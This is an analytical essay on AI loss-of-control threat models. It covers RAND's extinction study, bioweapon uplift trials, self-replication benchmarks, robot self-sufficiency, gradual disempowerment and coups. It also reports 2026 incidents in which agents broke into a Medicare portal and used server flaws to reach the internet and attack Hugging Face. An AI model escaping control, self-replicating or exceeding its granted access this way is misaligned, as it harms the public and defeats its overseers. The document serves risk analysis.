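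In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky likewise argues that AI need not be superhuman to win. "Merely human-level" systems could become dangerous if they quickly came to rival humanity in total population and resources. Chan and colleagues' estimate that one company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers makes such a large AI population easier to imagine. It is less helpful for imagining how AI would gain comparable resources, since the company would own the computers those researchers ran on.

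*AI-kills-everyone scenarios* describes a scenario based on ordinary technology, in which an AI takes over a country, builds a robotic infrastructure there and only then releases biological weapons. By then, it already has territory, factories and workers that cannot fall ill. People might have lost any chance of regaining control at the first or second step.

Christiano and Yudkowsky differ mainly about how suddenly AI would improve. If progress is fairly smooth, as Christiano expects, routes to loss of control that need only known technology should become possible before ones that need a scientific revolution. A sudden jump could produce a system capable of both at once. The steady growth researchers have measured so far fits Christiano's view better, but an intelligence explosion could change that.

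### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

A team at RAND tried to answer this question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try, and counted only the death of every human as extinction.

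| Scenario | Conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and dispersed |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction cannot be ruled out | Isolated communities would survive the first wave |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to hide chemical production on an enormous scale |

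The nuclear finding assumes an AI that could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The team still expected survivors, because the warheads could not irradiate all farmland or produce as much ash as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore also have to find and kill people who had isolated themselves. In the third scenario, an AI would need a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, but it would still be very hard to hide from international monitoring.

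The team concluded that an AI would need four things in every scenario:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the key physical systems, such as weapons launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers.

An AI that lacked any one of the four capabilities would fail. Designing weapons is not one of them, although it is a step in the pathogen scenario. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

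The strict standard makes the study less reassuring than it sounds, because eight hundred thousand scattered survivors could not control an advanced AI if one were still running. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as expecting that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI's need to manage without human maintainers therefore matters for loss of control as well as for extinction. The team also recognised that an attacker could combine methods, so that no single method would have to be as lethal.

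In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, criticised the RAND team for assuming that a far more intelligent system would limit itself to three methods people already know. A reader replied that such a critic should offer at least one other method. Studying known methods cannot rule out unknown ones, but pointing to unknown methods does not help anyone estimate the danger.

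### Threats and military victory

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection was that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it would have unlimited time to do whatever it wanted with the population.

This ratio excludes the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the bombing, and it doesn't account for the German army, which was already in the country and could occupy it. Britain was bombed but not invaded, and it did not surrender. The Blitz killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, a much larger share of the population, so the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a threat will work.

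A threat suits an AI that still needs human workers, because it leaves them alive. So while AI lacks robots, weapons design could more plausibly be the last missing capability for coercion than for the other two uses of a weapon. But making a threat would reveal the AI, and governments could then cut power to its data centres unless it had copies they could not find or could strike back before they finished. It would also have to convince them that it would not use the weapon if they obeyed, since people who expect to die anyway have no reason to give in.

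An AI that had such a weapon would then have to make people obey for years, while some of them looked for ways to disable the weapon or shut the AI down. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not gain control of the Soviet Union. American leaders never tried to use the monopoly for world conquest, and an AI might have fewer scruples. Even so, the case shows that a state can have a uniquely destructive weapon and still fail to stop a rival from building one.

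To win outright, an AI would have to disable its opponents before they could respond. Jim Mitre of RAND told US lawmakers in 2025 that advanced AI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). His example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch one in return. The weapon in this example is hacking ability, and Mitre was mainly describing what one state might do to another. An AI fighting a nuclear-armed state would also have to prevent physical attacks on the buildings that house its chips.

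### From a design to a weapon

A new physical weapon requires production and delivery as well as design. An AI can do the design on a computer, but production and delivery need equipment, materials and manual work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its biological attacks killed nobody. Its members lacked some of the expertise that an AI might supply, so the case shows that resources are not enough without knowledge. It leaves open whether knowledge from an AI would be enough for people without experience.

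Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. The models had no safety filters for the study. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

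Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI got further through the tasks, though, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

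So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

The AI models often gave wrong answers on the task that required detailed analysis, and novices could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used AI more did not do better on the one task where researchers could check.

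These results may understate the danger from the systems of late 2026, because the models tested date from mid-2025. But the researchers made the work easier by supplying a complete laboratory and materials and by testing the steps separately. Nobody had to produce or deliver a weapon, so even a much higher success rate would have left large parts of the problem untested.

The trial also differs from a takeover because the novices decided what to ask and the models responded. A misaligned AI could direct the work from start to finish, hire experienced scientists under a pretext, or use laboratories where robots do much of the handling. Each option would remove some of the obstacles the novices met, but would also give outside suppliers and experts more chances to recognise what the AI was doing.

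Companies have had to set safety rules without waiting for better trials. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons, which could do far more damage.

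In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. This is consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues, because Mythos 5 is about a year newer than most of the models they tested, and well-resourced attackers already have the laboratories and practical skills that the novices lacked.

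Both thresholds measure how much a model would help human attackers, who choose the goal and do the physical work. A model could therefore cross CB-2 while having no way to produce or release a weapon itself. A model below the threshold could still be dangerous if it ran many copies of itself and employed experts. Anthropic's finding suggests that AI had not mastered the design of new biological weapons by mid-2026, but it is a company's judgement about its own product and does not measure the ability to take over.

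### Weapons that armies already have

An AI could use existing weapons instead of designing and producing new ones. Armed forces have drones and other systems that can find or attack targets with little human involvement, and they are adding more AI to these systems. An AI would need access to the weapons, which it might get by hacking or by a government putting it in command.

RAND's extinction team found the same two possibilities for nuclear weapons and a third, in which an AI deceives the people authorised to launch them. According to *Yes RAND*, the team considered deception and unauthorised access serious risks even though neither would cause extinction. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a chapter on global catastrophic risk, calls for more study of where AI intersects with technologies as destructive as these.

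Civilian robots might eventually serve this purpose too. According to another RAND paper, in a future where robots are far more common, millions of them could be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. The paper also says that the benefits of robots are likely to outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices are likely to reduce the danger if owners apply them properly. An update that reached every robot of one model would miss those from other manufacturers, and owners could switch off any robot they had time to reach.

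Military weapons also need people to load, fuel and repair them. A swarm of armed drones could seize a building or kill a government's leaders, but without ground crews it would stop flying within hours or days. An AI would therefore need human supporters or capable robots to hold what it had seized, as the leaders of a coup need soldiers who keep following orders. An AI with such help might succeed with existing weapons, without designing new ones.

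## Must an AI be able to survive without human labour?

Whether AI could escape human control before robots can replace human workers depends on what kind of independence a takeover requires. Even armed drones need ground crews. If AI had to manage without such workers, it could not take over until robots could do their jobs, however advanced its other abilities were.

A weakly independent AI earns or steals money, rents computers with it and keeps itself running inside the human economy. It has escaped its developer but still uses electricity and chips that people supply. In the strong form of independence, AI systems and robots run the power stations, mines, chip factories and repair shops without any people.

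### Surviving inside the human economy

Weak independence is mostly the ability to replicate autonomously. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, divides replication into four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it and keeping that copy running. AISI's RepliBench tests parts of each stage with tasks such as passing the identity checks that financial services require or buying computing power from a cloud provider.

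The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines. UK AISI judged that models were still unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing.

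A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. But if it could make ten attempts without anyone noticing, it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk of detection may therefore matter more than the success rate on any one stage.

The tests are also easier than real life because they use simulated versions of services such as payment processors. UK AISI regards them mainly as a way to rule out self-replication, since a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but passing them all doesn't prove that it can. More recently, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) reported that the most successful model they tested copied an AI system onto vulnerable machines in 81% of attempts. The AISI figures are therefore probably out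 of date, at least for installing a copy.

A copy of an AI might pay for its own server by working. Suppose it rents the server for $480 a day and earns $600 a day. If the copies spend all their income on rent, 100 of them can pay for 125 the next day. At that rate, one copy would become a million in about two months.

In practice, the copies would run out of customers and chips long before then. They would compete with the model's developer, which could sell the same work legally and might have far more chips, so they would probably earn much less than $600. They could turn to crime, but that would give the police and cloud companies more reason to look for them. Even at the hypothetical growth rate of 25% a day, the population would stop growing if people found and removed 20% of the copies each day.

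A few copies of an AI might still survive for years by moving between careless cloud providers. Nobody would control them, and removing the last one might be extremely expensive, so the situation would meet part of Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control. But people would still control almost everything else. To threaten that control, the copies would need other abilities, or far more computing power than they could rent without attracting attention.

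### What running without people would take

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed a precise version of strong independence in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She calls it a completely self-sufficient AI population: if every human suddenly died, the AI systems and their machines could keep making more copies indefinitely. They would have to do at least the following:

- maintain the power stations and the grid;
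- repair the data centres and replace worn-out equipment;
- mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make chips from them;
- build new data centres and power stations;
- build and repair the robots that do all this;
- find substitutes when a material or a source of energy runs short.

Cotra's milestone depends on both what AI systems can do and what people have let them do. An AI might know how to run a power station through robots, but if people still did the work, the station might have no robots for it to use.

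A data centre would keep running for a while after its staff disappeared, since much of its cooling and software runs automatically. The grid would probably be the weak point, because coal-fired power stations need fuel deliveries and crews have to repair broken power lines. If the grid failed, backup generators would typically have fuel for hours or days. A site with its own solar panels and batteries could last much longer, but its pumps, fans and chips would gradually wear out. If a fifth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would be left after five years.

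An AI with a well-prepared site and some robots might use those years to build more robots. Cotra thinks AI systems in this position could struggle to build them quickly enough, but she says they might find a creative solution. The hardest part would probably be making new chips. In a debate with Cotra in Asterisk, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind. He thought it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know isn't written down.

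Cotra answered that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge before any such disaster, because the shortage of chips already limits their growth. She added that a sufficiently intelligent system might work out the missing knowledge by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and experimenting. This second answer is weaker if experiments use up scarce parts, since an isolated AI could not order replacements.

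### What robots can do in 2026

Cotra says companies now build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but she agrees that they are not very useful yet. She and Lee disagree about why. Cotra suspects the main problem is their control software, so better AI could make existing bodies far more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely, while robots find it hard to pick up a delicate object without crushing it.

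Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, sides with Cotra. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. Since the late 1940s, people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, and later to perform surgery. These machines can do skilled work when a person controls them, so Binder concludes that control has been the missing part. AI is starting to provide it. Robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

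Binder also points out that amputees have farmed and welded using a prosthesis with two rigid hooks and no sense of touch. This is good evidence that many jobs don't require a human hand. But an amputee may have another hand, and can feel through the rest of the body how hard a tool is pushing back, so the comparison makes the hardware problem look somewhat easier than it is.

Price is less of an obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it worked day and night. If it worked at half a person's speed for eight hours a day, it would take 250 days. That would still be a good investment if the robot lasted several years.

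Lee's main doubt is whether a robot would earn more than it costs. If an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, repairs could easily exceed its earnings. He also warned that he had been too optimistic about robots before. Six years earlier he had reported on Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, and thought they would soon be everywhere. They already worked well, and the company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere.

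The relevant evidence in this dispute would be how many hours robots work between failures, how much of the repair work other robots can do, and how well robots cope with tasks nobody has trained them on. A laundry-folding video or a price list can't settle it. Cotra would like to see a graph of how robot hands are improving, alongside one of how many humanoid robots companies are making.

### How fast robots could multiply

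The number of robots matters as much as their skill. Cotra guesses that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems. If each robot could replace one person, ten million robots would be at the low end of what AI would need. Growing from 10,000 robots to ten million would take about ten doublings, which is ten years at one doubling a year or two and a half years at one doubling a quarter.

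Binder argues that roughly the yearly rate is realistic once AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. The United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because there would be nobody to staff them. If factories could make their own workers, a country could use most of its output to build more factories and robots, which would build still more. Binder calls this an industrial explosion. It resembles the software feedback loop in AI research, but it runs through physical goods.

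To estimate its speed, Binder used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. They show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Binder replaced workers with robots and computer chips, then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, which was roughly one doubling a year. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed this rate, because they are a small part of total output.

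| Assumption | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration of very fast growth | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Binder's main estimate | About 1 year | About 10 years |
| Half of output goes to people instead of growth | 20 months | Almost 17 years |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear replace fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 | Roughly 15 to 20 years |

Robots could initially multiply faster than this because they would start as a tiny part of the economy and could use existing factories, metal and motors. In Binder's model of the transition, robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. If the number of robots went from 10,000 to ten million in four years, it would double about every five months. Electricity would grow more slowly, taking about four years to double and another two to double again.

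These estimates describe what would happen after AI can do people's cognitive work, and Binder does not think current systems are close to that. The calculation also assumes that such AI would have all the practical knowledge each industry needs. A table of purchases records the silicon and electricity a chip factory buys, but not what its engineers know. If Lee is right about how much of that knowledge is unwritten, chip production could fall behind the rest of the economy and slow everything that depends on it. But Binder also leaves out new inventions, which would probably make growth faster.

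Fast growth also would not necessarily make AI self-sufficient. Binder considers a world where people still have to do one task in 20. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could all move to the remaining one. The last few tasks are therefore a minor problem for growth, but they could decide whether humans keep control, because the people doing them could halt the whole system.

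### When AI might become self-sufficient

Cotra thinks AI could be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will be within ten. Lee gives less than a 10% chance of this happening within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. In Asterisk, he compared the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes surpass birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Robots made of steel and plastic might likewise never match the human hand, which can heal itself.

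Little of the gap between Lee's and Cotra's estimates comes from how fast factories can make robots. Lee expects that going from a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots will take 10 to 20 years. Starting from 10,000 robots, that would require 13 to 17 doublings, so his estimate implies roughly one doubling a year. Most of his 50 years must therefore be spent waiting for a robot that is good and durable enough to be worth copying. Cotra thinks that intelligent software could make today's robot bodies, or slightly better ones, good enough.

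Lee and Cotra also disagree about how completely companies would automate. Lee expects it to be cheaper to combine a specialised machine with a person who does the remaining 1% to 5% of the job than to automate the whole job. For example, a factory robot bolted to the floor does not need legs if someone can carry parts to it. Employing this person would add little to the company's costs but would keep AI dependent on people. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, because they are short of capacity and have few cultural objections.

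Lee also mentions that very intelligent systems could get round the problem by inventing small self-copying machines based on biology. This would be similar to the molecular manufacturing Yudkowsky had in mind, and the same doubts apply about whether anyone can build such machines. She doesn't rule it out, but thinks it might take decades.

Cotra, who invented the milestone of strong independence, does not accept that it is necessary for any loss of control. She thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and firmly control it, while people still did essential physical jobs. If strong independence were necessary, Lee's forecast would be very reassuring, because people would have decades in which they could refuse to maintain the machines, however fast automated AI research and hacking advanced.

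### People as the AI's workforce

People already do all the physical work that AI systems need, usually without knowing or caring what the software is for. An electrician at a data centre works for the pay, and a copper miner in Chile may not know that the copper will end up in a data centre. An AI that controlled a company's bank account and management could keep paying both. Most workers would not need to be persuaded of anything or even know that their employer had changed.

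Cotra and Lee discussed a more extreme version in which the AI tells people exactly what to do through earpieces and watches through cameras on their heads. The workers would not need much expertise because the AI would supply it. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people cheaply, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. If robots develop as slowly as Lee expects, there could be a long period in which AI is intelligent enough to direct an economy but still needs people to carry out its instructions.

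Such an AI's security would depend on how many people it needed. Cotra suggested that a thousand unskilled people might eventually be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee thought the number would be far higher because the remaining jobs, such as dealing with a jammed machine at a mine or climbing a telephone pole, are scattered around the world.

An AI that depended on tens of millions of workers could hardly keep its position secret, and it would have to prevent strikes in many countries at once. If it needed only a thousand, it could pay them extremely well, choose supporters, or threaten them and their families. Cotra therefore wants researchers to work out how many people the AI supply chain needs and track how that number falls. Nobody seems to have made this count, so her figure of tens of millions is a guess.

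Timing matters as well as the total, because some workers could stop an AI much sooner than others. If power-station staff walked out, its data centres could lose power within days, but if chip-factory workers walked out, it could keep using its existing chips for years. An AI with robots for power, cooling and basic repairs would have escaped the most urgent threat long before it could make a chip, and could spend the following years training replacements for the chip makers. People might lose control at the start of that period, years before the AI met Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency.

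Coercing a large workforce would be harder. Dictators need officials and police to find out who is disobeying, and these people may lie, take bribes or change sides. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that AI surveillance should reduce this problem for future dictators. An AI could monitor every worker through a headset without human informers. But without armed robots, it would still depend on loyal human guards to punish workers who took their headsets off.

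An AI would also find it much easier to pay or force people to continue existing work than to start new work. A company's staff might keep working for months under managers they distrusted, especially if stopping would cut off electricity to hospitals as well as to the AI. Building an industrial base for the AI from nothing would require far more cooperation and give people many more chances to ask what it was for. Relying on human labour is therefore much more plausible for an AI that already has an accepted role in the economy than for an escaped copy running on a rented server.

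### Losing influence without a takeover

As long as AI needs human workers, those workers have some power over it and its owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose that power without any AI system seeking control or suddenly becoming more capable. This is the passive form of loss of control. The paper's argument starts from the reasons economies and governments serve people reasonably well today.

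Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people. Someone who wants coffee can get it because farmers, drivers and baristas benefit from providing it. The customer can pay because an employer needs the customer's work. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. A government likewise has to keep its population at least minimally healthy and cooperative to collect taxes and recruit soldiers.

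If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for most workers, companies that keep people in charge would lose business to faster competitors that don't. Students and employers would stop investing in skills that a machine may soon have, which would make replacing people even more attractive. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money lobbying for laws that favour it. Governments that get most of their revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters.

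Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, thanks to shares or government payments, but have a shrinking say in how the economy runs. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment would be hard to recognise as a loss of control while it was happening, because growth and living standards might look excellent.

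This route requires AI that can do ordinary work well and cheaply enough, including making decisions about hiring and investment. It doesn't require superhuman hacking, persuasion or weapons. Robots would extend automation to physical work, which might otherwise be the main thing people still had to offer. Binder compares the result to states that live on oil and can ignore their citizens, and thinks full automation could make every state like this. An automated country would also need fewer soldiers, so its rulers would have one less reason to care about its citizens.

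Norway, however, has remained a stable democracy since it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government has another source of income. Retired people also have a lot of political influence in many countries, although few of them work. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and pay income tax, and pensioners live among relatives and voters who expect to retire themselves. Neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

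Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the theory on sociological grounds. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, each change reinforces the others, and Jedlička objects that nothing counteracts them. Real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and form movements. They also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expected AI to make them powerless might revolt or vote for severe restrictions well before it could do so.

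Jedlička is right that the theory gives conflict too small a role, and conflict makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they answer that the pressures spread. A government might try to protect jobs, for example, but the companies replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence both the government and public opinion. The theory therefore allows for resistance but gives a reason to expect it to fail. Jedlička's argument doesn't imply that a revolt would restore human control, since he thinks conflict could send events in several directions.

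The disagreement is partly about timing. A strike works only while an employer needs the strikers, so workers would have to strike before automation had gone very far. At that stage many people would still have jobs, and the danger would be easy to dismiss. Binder expects the factories to move to wherever the robots are legal, so workers would also have to succeed in more than one country.

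## How much could human and institutional resistance change the ranking?

A strike against automation can succeed only if workers see the danger, agree that it is real, have some way to stop the machines, and act before robots can replace them. Any other attempt to keep AI systems under control depends on the same four things:

- noticing, which means that someone discovers an AI system doing something it should not;
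- agreeing on what is happening and who or what is responsible;
- being able to act, with enough legal authority, equipment and staff;
- acting in time, before the system can undo or withstand the response.

Resistance needs all four steps to succeed, so it is only about as strong as its weakest step. Suppose people have a 10% chance of noticing a takeover attempt and a 90% chance of success at each of the other three steps, which gives them an overall chance of about 7%. Making the other three steps certain would raise it to only 10%, whereas a 50% chance of noticing would raise it to 36%. The five candidate capabilities make different steps harder, so judging which capability would come first depends partly on which steps people are bad at.

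### Reasons to expect strong resistance

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that an AI would have little advantage over people in a long contest of strategy. They accepted that AI would surpass people at hacking, software engineering and parts of science. But they thought the relevant contest was between an AI with long-term goals and people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals, such as writing a program that passes a given test. They compared this to a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers.

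Barak and Edelman doubted that the all-AI company would win, because extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. Better computers have greatly improved weather forecasts for the next few days, but at long range even the best model does little better than a simple rule of thumb. Politics and business are similarly unpredictable. They also cited the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the company heads earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

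The Swedish scores are weak evidence about AI because they compare people with one another, and no person can work day and night or run a million copies of themselves. A reader of the essay also objected that an AI would need only one long-term plan that people could not match. The point about unpredictability is more persuasive. It counts against any takeover route that needs many things to go as planned for years, such as secretly guiding a politician to power or foreseeing how the world will react to a pandemic. It counts much less against hacking, where a few hours of superior skill may be enough.

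Barak and Edelman's second reason was that they expected developers to train powerful systems mainly on short tasks, but recent evidence has weakened it. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it for success. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, the system will reach its reward 36% of the time after 20 actions but only 0.6% of the time after 100, so long tasks give it very little to learn from. But according to OpenAI, the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion had been trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Persisting for several days is still far from planning for years, but developers are clearly trying to lengthen the tasks their systems can do.

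In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more trust in institutions. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. People decide how much power to give a system when they deploy it, and in risky fields they usually want to see it work reliably in less important jobs first. They can also limit each system to the access its task requires, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments of 2026 do not refute this, since researchers asked participants for a small donation at most.

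This argument applies better to hospitals and banks than to AI companies, which give their own systems access to code and computers because it speeds up their work. It also depends on systems getting only the power that people grant them. In July, OpenAI's agents, which had permission to fetch software packages from an internal server, used flaws in that server to reach the internet. Careful deployment therefore has to include protecting the infrastructure around a system from the system itself.

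Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that in the AI 2027 scenario, AI's powers of attack grow enormously while people's defences hardly improve. In one ending, AI kills people with biological weapons. Buterin argued that a civilisation with such advanced biology could also have much better air filtering and rapid tests for new infections. He also expected computer security to favour defenders eventually, and suggested that people could have personal AI systems to protect them from manipulation.

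Better defences have to be in place before an attack, though, and an air filter protects only the buildings that have one. Personal AI systems would need to be independent of the AI doing the manipulating. The case for defence got some support in July, when Hugging Face ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, with help from a freely available Chinese model, as Tom's Hardware reports. People using one developer's AI stopped a large group of agents built on another's, but only after the agents had taken credentials and private data.

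### Why resistance might still fail

Holden Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes, also from 2022, does not require AI to be better at strategy than people. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies could try many plans, abandon the ones that failed and respond to surprises, so they would not need to predict the distant future. Their success would still depend on whether the computers' owners switched them off.

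Past coups give some reason to doubt that people and institutions would resist a takeover. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group of people could use AI to seize a state. It points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, usually several hundred soldiers each, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Soldiers may stay there because they do not know what others will do. In February 1981, about 200 members of Spain's Civil Guard seized the parliament in Madrid while several senior commanders hesitated. The coup attempt collapsed after King Juan Carlos appeared on television that night and told the armed forces to defend the constitution. The broadcast let every officer know that the others had heard the same order.

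This part of the comparison also applies to AI. A system that could forge orders, block real ones or flood the news with contradictory reports could keep people waiting at the decisive moment, even if it convinced nobody to support it. The comparison applies almost completely if the AI works through a human leader, because officers would see an ordinary coup. Forethought warns that plotters might unknowingly rely on misaligned systems that only pretended to be loyal. Their coup could succeed until the AI systems took power from them.

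The comparison with a coup is weaker for an AI that acts openly in its own name. Officers who stand aside during a coup can usually expect the new rulers to need an army. They would have much less reason to stand aside for an AI that they thought might have no use for people. Coup leaders also tend to start with rank, personal loyalties and some claim to authority, all of which an AI would have to get from someone. And a coup takes over only one country, so other governments would keep their own armies and data centres, though Forethought thinks very rapid AI development might let the leading country dominate the rest.

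Forethought's larger worry is that AI could remove the need for human supporters. If robots and AI systems loyal to one leader replaced soldiers, officials and workers, mutinies and general strikes would be impossible. This would require AI far more capable than today's, and the most direct version would also require armies to deploy it. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. The same rules would also hinder a misaligned AI, unless the suppliers had all built their products on the same model.

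### How quickly people responded in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 provide some measurable response times. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Hugging Face intrusion followed in July. The Medicare dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages the government tabled in parliament in November. Most of the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

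| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| The victim finds out | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | During the attack |
| OpenAI finds out | By 12 August | 20 July |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 10 September | 20 July |
| The public finds out | Late September | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Main action | Australia takes the portal offline on 15 September | OpenAI blocks the evaluation on 20 July and shuts down the last known copy of the main model family on 29 July |

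In the Medicare case, detecting the breach took the longest. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent broke in, and the agency that runs it didn't know about the breach for the first 84. OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed old training and evaluation records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

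The government was also slow. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw after a weekend had passed, and the portal went offline more than five and a half days after the email arrived. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on the ninth day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrative control across several clusters. Officials had rated the Medicare breach as low-impact, so they might move much faster in an emergency, but they would first have to recognise it as one.

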